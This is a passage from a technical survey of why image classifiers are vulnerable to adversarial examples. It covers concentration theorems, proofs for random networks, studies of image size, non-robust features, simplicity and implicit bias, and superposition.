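where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative Gaussian probability. Most points lie close to the equator, so this height is also roughly the average distance to the cap. No other arrangement of the errors can make the average distance larger.

With an error rate of 1% and 500 dimensions, the limit is $2.33/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.104. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. Even an ideal boundary, midway between the two spheres, would be 0.15 from the inner one. Doubling the distance to the nearest error would require reducing the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

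Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task. For every network that made enough errors to measure an error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. Another network made no errors on 20 million random points, but projected gradient descent along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

The argument does not apply to a classifier with no errors. One of the designs, a network with quadratic units, has an ellipsoid as its boundary, and it classifies every point correctly if all 500 axes of the ellipsoid have lengths between 1 and 1.3. When the team trained it on a practically unlimited supply of points, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on a million points, 325 of the 500 axes had lengths outside this range, yet its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. Errors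 are this rare because the contributions of the many axes average out at a random point, but an attacker can still find them by moving a point along the worst axes.

The limit is much less restrictive for real images. By cutting off one end of a direction in which MNIST digits vary strongly, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate alone does not force its errors to be that close.

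### Theorems for any classifier

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to any concentrated set of inputs. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than a distance $b$ from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error.

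The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of the inputs lie farther than $b$ from every error. By the definition of $\alpha$, all but a share $\alpha(b)$ of inputs then lie within $b$ of this half. But none of the errors do, and they make up more than $\alpha(b)$ of inputs, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the inputs lie within $b$ of an error. Applying the definition again to these inputs shows that all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of inputs lie within $b + b_2$ of an error.

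For example, suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent random values and a classifier has an error rate of 1%. The paper's concentration bound then implies that an attacker can cause errors on 99% of images by changing at most 169 values (5.5%) in each. But the values of neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated in this sense.

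Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that applies even to classifiers without errors. Its inputs lie in the cube of images whose $n$ pixel values run from 0 to 1. It makes two assumptions about a class $c$:

- The classifier assigns the label $c$ to at most half of the cube.
- Images of class $c$ are not too crowded together. Their probability density never exceeds $U_c$, on a scale where uniform noise has a density of 1.

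For any distance $\varepsilon$, a random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label, with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The statement of the theorem prints $2\pi$ in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that its proof gives $\pi$.

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, $U_c$ is 10, and at least 93% of images are within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 of another label. For a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is a change of about 0.018 per pixel value, or less than five steps on the 255-step scale. For a 224 × 224 photograph, it is less than one step.

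The theorem is much weaker for $\ell_\infty$ limits. If the true label depends only on whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5, the boundary is a plane through the middle of the cube. A change of 8/255 per value can flip the label of only 6% of uniformly random images.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption about how images arise instead of how densely they fill the cube. In their model, a generator turns a vector of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers into an image. The generator must be smooth, so that moving the vector by some distance changes the image by at most $L$ times as much. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, the share that a change of length $\eta$ or less can push across the boundary is at least

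$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

A change of length $2L$ is therefore enough for at least 83% of images. If the images are scaled to an average length of about $\sqrt{d}$ and $L$ is 1, this change is 20% of an image's length when $d$ is 100 and 2% when $d$ is 10,000. The generator also produces the altered images, so they lie on the data manifold. By a related theorem, two classifiers that rarely disagree on generated images share many adversarial changes, which would help explain transfer.

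For a CIFAR-10 generator with 100 inputs, the bound implies that changes of at most 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of images. The team's attacks fooled an ordinary network on a quarter of images with changes of only 0.02%, and an adversarially trained network with changes of 0.2%. The theorem therefore allows classifiers about 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network, and it does not explain why such small changes were enough.

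### Do natural images meet the conditions?

Shafahi and colleagues argued that the distribution of images matters more than their dimension. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable $\ell_2$ robustness then grows by a factor of $b$. The length of the image grows by the same factor, so the enlarged digits are fundamentally no easier to attack. In experiments, ordinary networks were less robust on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, yet attacks on CIFAR-10 networks succeeded with much smaller changes. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the digits being more crowded together, which makes $U_c$ larger and the guarantee weaker.

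In their 2026 study of input size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how crowded real image classes are by calculating the volume of a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about $e^{-0.80\,n}$ at 32 × 32 pixels, where $n$ is 3,072, and about $e^{-2.91\,n}$ at 96 × 96 pixels, where $n$ is 27,648.

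If a class occupies such a small volume, its density must be enormous, and at 32 × 32 pixels $U_c$ would be at least $e^{2458}$. Shafahi and colleagues' bound then gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 28, more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two images of uniform noise. Real adversarial changes are hundreds of times smaller.

The volume estimates are rough. The seed dataset has only 300 photographs per class, and the team made about 100 altered copies of each to get enough points for the calculation. New photographs could fall outside the box. But a box always includes some empty space around the images, which makes the estimate too large. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because the bound would be useless even if the exponent were a hundredth as large.

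Concentrating a class in a small volume makes robustness possible but does not guarantee it, since two such classes can still touch. According to a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, cited by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small volume, and is guaranteed to exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

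In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that images from different classes in standard image datasets are farther apart than twice the usual attack limit. The sets of allowed changes around them therefore do not overlap, so some classifier could be both accurate and robust on those images. This does not settle what happens for images outside the datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues' trial with human viewers also suggests that a few CIFAR-10 images may be closer to another class than the distances between photographs indicate.

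The theorems apply to any way of assigning labels, including a person's judgement, so if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot meet the theorems' conditions. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi draw this conclusion and suggest that a realistic generator of images must be low-dimensional or not smooth. But they assume that people are robust, which is hard to test. Most adversarial changes that people have seen were computed to fool networks, and nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's judgement to search for the changes that would fool people best.

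### Random networks

Another group of theorems assumes almost nothing about the images. These theorems apply to a fixed input and a network whose weights are chosen at random, as they are before training starts.

A linear classifier shows why the boundary should then be close. Its score is $w \cdot x$, where the $d$ entries of $w$ are independent Gaussian numbers. The boundary is a plane through the origin with a random direction, and its distance from $x$ is about

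$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} \approx \frac{|Z|\,\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian number. For a CIFAR-10 image with a length of 28, the typical distance is about 0.34. That is about 1% of the image's length, and for larger images the percentage is smaller.

Several research groups have proved that deep, fully connected networks with random weights also have boundaries at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. A proof for convolutional networks took longer because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that these networks have adversarial examples, but the distance it established was not the smallest possible, and it gave no method for finding the examples.

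Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps. They prove that for any fixed input whose values are at most 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. The step's length is bounded by a constant regardless of image size. Since an image's own length grows roughly as the square root of its number of values, the step is a smaller fraction of that length in larger images.

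The proof shows that three things are very likely to be true of the network's output $H$:

- At the input, $|H|$ is at most some constant $a$.
- The gradient at the input has length at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

As the input moves in a straight line in the direction that pushes the output towards zero, the output then changes at a rate of at least $2C/3$ throughout. Over a distance of $2a/C$ it changes by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so its sign flips. This theorem formalizes Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation for random networks, which are nearly linear over this distance.

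The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too quickly, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLUs. A greater limitation is that the theorem does not cover trained networks, because training changes the weights. Melamed and colleagues' result suggests how random and trained networks could be connected, since a trained network in their model keeps the random network's sensitivity to changes perpendicular to the data.

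### Do larger images make networks easier to fool?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of image size directly. They took three collections of large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, so that the content stayed the same. The tasks were to tell apart 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators. For each collection and size, they trained 16 networks, combining four designs with four training methods or defences. They then used projected gradient descent to look for the smallest change that fooled each network on each image.

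The table gives the size of the change that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of images, calculated from the reported mean squared errors.

| Images | Change per pixel value, 64 pixels | Change per pixel value, 400 pixels | $\ell_2$ length, 64 pixels | $\ell_2$ length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

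The change per pixel value shrinks by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7, so the attack becomes harder to see. But the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, while the $\ell_2$ norm of the images grows by a factor of 6.25. If larger images only repeated the same pixels, the best achievable distance would also grow by a factor of 6.25, as Shafahi and colleagues proved for enlarged digits. For classes spread evenly in the cube, the distance stays constant. The measured growth lies between these two cases.

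Some of the added vulnerability of larger images may come from the attacker's ability to use finer patterns, and not from how the network or its training depends on dimension. One of the four designs uses a frozen copy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the part of the network that interprets the image always receives the same number of values. Even so, the mean squared error needed to fool this design on seeds without any defence fell by a factor of ten between the smallest and largest images. An attacker who can only change a 64 × 64 image is limited to coarse patterns after the enlargement, while one who starts from 400 × 400 pixels can also use fine ones.

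The study also measured targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. Averaged over the possible labels, these needed changes about 1.5 to 2 times as large as attacks that could produce any wrong label. So most images are close to the regions of many other classes, as well as to their nearest boundary.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not tell whether geometry or network design makes larger images more vulnerable. Their volume estimates rule out the existing concentration theorems as the explanation, but a theorem with weaker assumptions might still apply. An attack may also be better at finding adversarial examples at some image sizes than at others.

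### How large is the set of inputs that a network calls a cat?

In their March 2026 paper, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli attribute the vulnerability to the network's own classes. They define a perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 90%. They argue that, for an undefended network, this set extends in so many directions that every image is close to it. An image of a dog would then always be close to an input that the network confidently labels "cat".

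To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it by gradient ascent until the network's confidence in the chosen class passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times per class and estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it equals

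$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This estimate is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The other estimate uses the ratio of the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It can handle samples that lie on a curved surface, but it gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

| CIFAR-10 inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
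|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a class by an undefended network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Assigned to a class by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images of a class | about 10 | about 20 |

The contrast is between 3,060 and 10 dimensions by one measure, and between at least 500 and 20 by the other. The often-quoted contrast between 3,060 and 20 mixes the two measures. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for an undefended network and about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

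Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the difference between networks and people an exponential misalignment. They make the link to distance precise for a simple shape. If the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ of the $D$ dimensions and a random centre, its average squared distance from a random point of the cube is about

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2,$$

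where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term comes from the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, since two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. With the radii used in the paper, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

This model supports the trend but not the size of the effect. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an image is typically 0.1 from the decision boundary of an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Even if the ellipsoid were large enough to remove the second term, the 12 dimensions missing from 3,072 would still leave a distance of 1.4.

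If the hypothesis is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional sets, and lower-dimensional sets should be farther from a random point. The team found both trends in 18 networks from RobustBench. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

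The samples also looked different to a person. Those from undefended networks and from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

### Does the high dimension come from the starting noise?

The sampling method casts doubt on the dimension estimates. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio equals the number of dimensions $D$, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images. Estimating it from $N$ samples gives a slightly lower figure, about $D/(1 + D/N)$, or 3,063 for a million images. The undefended network's figure of about 3,060 is almost exactly what the method would produce if gradient ascent did not move the noise at all. If the ImageNet estimate also used a million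 samples, pure noise would give about 131,000, which also agrees with the reported figure.

The undefended network's samples did move very little. The squared distances were close to zero, compared with an average of 512 between two independent noise images. The samples must therefore have kept nearly all the variation of the noise they started from, so we can learn little about the network from their participation ratio except that a short step was enough.

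The samples moved farther for the robust networks, and moving farther can by itself lower the participation ratio. Suppose gradient ascent adds as much total variance as the noise already had, but spreads it over only 100 directions. The participation ratio then falls from 3,072 to about 364, even though all the original noise is still present. So the two confirmed predictions may both reflect the same fact, that noise has to move farther in a more robust network before the network becomes confident.

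The fixed threshold of 90% adds to this effect. Undefended networks often assign at least 95% confidence to test images, but robust ones typically assign only 60 to 70% to those they classify correctly. A sample from a robust network therefore has to reach much higher confidence than a typical photograph, so it must move further even if the boundary is in the same place.

Strictly speaking, the set of inputs above the threshold has all 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust. A network's scores change continuously, so every input above the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that are also above it. The sets can still differ in how far they extend in each direction and how much of the cube they fill, but samples taken by stopping at the first confident point near a starting place are a poor guide to either.

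The finding about distance does not depend on these estimates. For any chosen class, nearly every noise image lies very close to inputs that an undefended network confidently assigns to that class, and robust networks have much less of this weakness. Salvatore and colleagues also started gradient ascent from photographs, with "truck" as the target, and found distances slightly shorter than those from noise but closely correlated with them. They did not report the dimension of those samples. If photographs that vary in about ten directions produced samples with a participation ratio near 3,060, the high dimension would have to come from the network, whereas a ratio that stayed near ten would mean that the high dimension seen with noise came from the starting points.

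## Does the cause lie in what networks learn rather than in boundary shape?

Distance, tilt and curvature describe where a network's decision boundary lies, but training determines its position. Several groups therefore look for the cause of adversarial examples in the patterns a network learns to use, and treat the boundary's shape as a consequence.

### Useful but fragile patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary images contain patterns that truly predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change. Training only for accuracy doesn't penalize a network for using these patterns, even if people can't see them.

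In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

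A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test.

To test whether such features matter in practice, the team changed the training images but kept ordinary training. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$ in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained (robust) network. They gave the new image the label of $x$. Since the random starting image has no connection with that label, patterns that the robust network ignores should no longer help predict the label. As a control, they built another set in the same way using an ordinary network.

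The table shows accuracy on the original test images, with and without attacks of limited $\ell_2$ length.

| Training | Unaltered | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

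Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain the right features. The control rules out the image processing as the reason, and the results were the same when the new network had a different architecture. But at the larger perturbation limit, the new network has less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. The tests also predate AutoAttack, although accuracy at the smaller limit levelled off at about 48% as the attack grew to 2,500 steps.

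### Learning from mislabelled images

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class, made a small adversarial change towards it (of length at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10), and labelled the image as that class. To a person, one of these images might look, for example, like a slightly noisy dog labelled "frog". They trained a new network only on these images, then tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

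With random targets, the new network's accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. With a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one, it was 43.7% and 64.4%. The fixed rule is the harder test because everything visible in the training images then points to the wrong class. A network that learned those visible features would score below the 10% expected by chance on the CIFAR-10 test images. The adversarial changes must therefore contain information that helps a network recognize real images of the target classes.

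This result is hard to explain if adversarial examples come only from overfitting or from leftover random weights. In Melamed and colleagues' model, for example, the vulnerable directions are perpendicular to all the data, so learning to use them would not help a network classify unaltered test images.

Several researchers published objections. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a small change can also shift robust features slightly towards the target, and showed that this leakage gives some test accuracy when the targets are random. Leakage cannot explain the result when a fixed rule sets the targets, because relying on robust features would then lower test accuracy. Goh also noted that the definition includes a feature made by adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that a network trained on changes to such a feature would not have generalised, so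 their experiments show more than their definition requires.

Nakkiran raised a different problem by constructing adversarial changes that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing. So some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and said their account does not exclude other causes. They also saw it as support for their explanation of transfer, since changes that contain no shared feature should not transfer. In their own test, they trained five architectures on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

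In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are. They tested them in self-supervised learning, where a network learns without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features were of little use there, unlike natural or robust ones. Encoders trained without labels on robust features were also largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Both results suggest that whether a feature is useful or robust depends partly on the training task, not only on the images.

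### A useful feature can tilt the boundary

The feature account and the geometric one meet in a simple model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed. Two classes have Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier labels $x$ by the sign of

$$x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu.$$

Dividing by the variance gives a large weight to any coordinate that differs only slightly between the classes but hardly varies within them.

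Suppose the class means are $(1, 0.05)$ and $(-1, -0.05)$, with standard deviations of 0.5 on the first coordinate and 0.02 on the second. A vertical boundary, which uses only the first coordinate, has an error rate of 2.3% and lies 1 unit from each class mean. The most accurate boundary has an error rate of 0.07%, but it is tilted 88 degrees from vertical and lies only 0.08 units from each mean.

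The boundary is tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt arises because the second coordinate predicts the label, not because of overfitting. More training data would only confirm that the coordinate is predictive. That fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that the success rate of ordinary attacks barely fell as the number of training images grew.

The model also shows what adversarial training does to the tilt. For small enough $\ell_2$ limits, it replaces $\Sigma$ with

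$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12 \Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac14 \Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the attack limit grows. With $\lambda = 10$, the tilt in the example shrinks to 11 degrees and the distance rises to 0.99, but the error rate goes back up to 2.2%. The boundary moves away from the data because the classifier gives up a useful feature.

### Do boundaries form only where the data differ?

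Jetley and colleagues linked the directions in which a network is vulnerable to the ones it uses to classify. They also confined the DeepFool attack to one subspace at a time. It needed only small changes in subspaces that preserved the recognisable content of the images, and large changes in the others. Some overlap between vulnerable directions and those used to classify is inevitable, because an attack can exploit only directions that the network responds to. In their review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly interpret the shared geometry of boundaries as a sign that networks rely on simple and brittle features.

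Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested the idea on data where they knew which direction was useful. The training set had 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. One direction separated the classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. They rotated the data at random so that the useful direction did not line up with any coordinate axis, then trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 units, which classified every test point correctly. They used DeepFool to measure how far 1,000 points were from the decision boundary within different subspaces.

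| Directions searched | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 noise directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| Three noise directions | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
| Three random directions | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

The boundary is about five times as far away in the noise directions as in the useful one. The network does not fully ignore the noise, but a flat boundary tilted by just 11 degrees would produce the same ratio. The classes are stated to be 10 apart, which would put a boundary midway between them at a distance of 5. But the paper calls 2.50 half the feature size, so the classes were probably 5 apart.

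For photographs, nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so the team divided images into spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail. For MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was much closer in low frequencies than in high ones. To test whether this pattern came from the images or from a built-in tendency of convolutional networks, the team swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained the same architectures again. The distances largely swapped too, so the pattern must come mainly from the data.

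On CIFAR-10, the boundary was about equally close at all frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images, the new network's boundary was much farther away in those directions, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was only about 3 points lower. A network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it relied heavily on fine detail that it did not need.

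Adversarial training had a less direct effect. It changed CIFAR-10 training images almost entirely in low frequencies, yet the distance to the boundary grew most in high frequencies. Slightly altering one useful feature can apparently make a network stop using another.

### Simple features win

A small shift in the training data can decide which feature a network uses. In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave a network two ways to separate the classes. Along one direction, the classes alternated in positions 10 units apart, so a boundary that passed between them many times could stay 5 units from every point. Along the other, a single flat boundary at zero separated the classes, but each point was only a small distance $\varepsilon$ from it. When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.5, it abruptly switched to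 the flat boundary, even though that boundary was about ten times closer to the data. The network classified all test points correctly in both cases.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this preference systematically in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. In one of their datasets, each of 50 coordinates predicts the label perfectly. One coordinate needs only one piece, a single threshold, while the other 49 each have five alternating bands and need four pieces.

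Trained networks used only the simple coordinate. Shuffling its values among the test points reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 coordinates had almost no effect. The networks relied on the simple coordinate even when noise limited its accuracy to 95% and the others remained perfectly predictive. Ensembles and adversarial training did not correct the bias on these datasets. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a general definition of the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

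Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to a network using any pattern that helps, including non-robust features. Shah and colleagues instead attribute it to simplicity bias, which makes the network ignore most of the patterns that would help, so an attacker has to reverse only one coordinate instead of 50.

However, a simple feature need not be fragile. Shah and colleagues also joined each MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks, and the networks used only the digit to classify the images. Fooling a network usually takes a much larger change on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so relying on the digit may even have made these networks harder to fool.

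### Why training can miss a robust network

Simplicity bias is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to select some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that implicit bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Their proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

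Their proof uses an earlier result about where such training ends up. Once the training loss is small enough, the weights $\theta$ approach, apart from their overall scale, a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that } y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example,}$$

where $N$ is the network's output. Training therefore favours small weights. For a linear classifier, small weights mean a distant boundary, but this does not hold for a network with a hidden layer.

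For example, suppose the data form $k = 100$ tight clusters in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ are perpendicular to one another and have length $\sqrt d$, or 55.4, and half of them have each label. A robust network can have one hidden unit for each cluster, with weights $2\mu_j/d$ and a bias of −1. Each unit outputs 1 at its own centre and 0 at the others. A change to the input shorter than $\sqrt d / 2$, or 27.7, can't switch off the right unit or switch on a wrong one.

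But two hidden units are enough to classify all the clusters. One has the weights

$$w_+ = \frac1d \sum_{y_j = +1} \mu_j,$$

and the other, which counts against the positive label, has the corresponding sum for the negative clusters. The output is again +1 or −1 at every centre. After rescaling each unit to make its weights as small as possible, the quantity $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ is about 0.26 for this network and 100 for the robust one.

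The small network is easy to fool because each unit adds up contributions from 50 clusters. Take a positive centre and subtract

$$z = \frac1k \sum_j y_j \mu_j.$$

The perturbation $z$ subtracts a hundredth of each positive centre and adds a hundredth of each negative one. This lowers the positive unit's output from 1 to 0.5 and raises the negative unit's from 0 to 0.5, so the two tie. The length of $z$ is $\sqrt{d/k}$, or 5.5, a fifth of what the robust network can withstand. The robust network avoids the tie because its biases cancel the small contributions.

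Vardi and colleagues proved that every solution of the kind that training approaches has this weakness if the training examples are nearly perpendicular. If neither class is rare, a change of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the network's label for every training example, where $m$ is the number of examples. The theorem holds for any network width and any starting weights, but it covers only training examples and requires fewer of them than input dimensions. In experiments, the same change also flipped the labels of almost all examples in much larger datasets.

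*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new test points and datasets of any size by requiring only the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular. The networks in the paper provably generalise well, so harmful overfitting does not explain their fragility. The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. If the clusters are as wide as it allows, its constants require data with more than a million dimensions, even for two clusters.

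The change $z$ depends only on the data, so it fools any network that training produces, and only its sign varies from one example to another. It points along the difference between the class averages, the direction that Tramèr and colleagues used to fool several kinds of model on MNIST. An example's component along $z$ is a non-robust feature, since it predicts the label but the change reverses it. The data can be classified robustly or non-robustly, and training selects a non-robust classifier.

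*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent produces hidden units of this kind, whose weights are averages of the useful features. It presents this averaging as a key cause of vulnerability in deep networks too.

A different network can avoid the problem. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that gradient flow finds a robust solution on similar clusters if the units use a polynomial version of the ReLU. Raising inputs to a power shrinks small ones relative to large ones, which may limit the total effect of many small contributions. Adversarial training does not remove the influence of implicit bias. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, showed that the optimiser and the architecture can both affect how robust the trained network is.

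### Features that share dimensions

A more recent explanation attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions that stand for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one feature slightly changes the apparent value of others. This interference does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can make many small effects add up.

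Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions stores 100 features as evenly as possible. The typical cosine between two feature directions is then about 0.2. Changing each of the other 99 features by 0.05, with the right signs, shifts the apparent value of the remaining one by about $99 \times 0.05 \times 0.2$, or 1, although the total length of the change is only 0.5. Without superposition, changing the other features would not affect that value.

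Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so they measured it indirectly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. But a robust network may retain less detail about each image, which would also make its activity easier to reconstruct.

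Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, connected superposition to the boundary directly. In their artificial task, a linear network squeezes its input through a narrow layer before choosing a class. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input into this layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the weights for two classes, the most effective change from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

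$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Attacks found by projected gradient descent had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. The agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula gives the normal to a flat boundary, which a gradient attack on a linear network should find anyway. A better test set the layer's width equal to the number of classes. The class directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

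They also measured how often attacks transferred between networks with different random starts. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs led to nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

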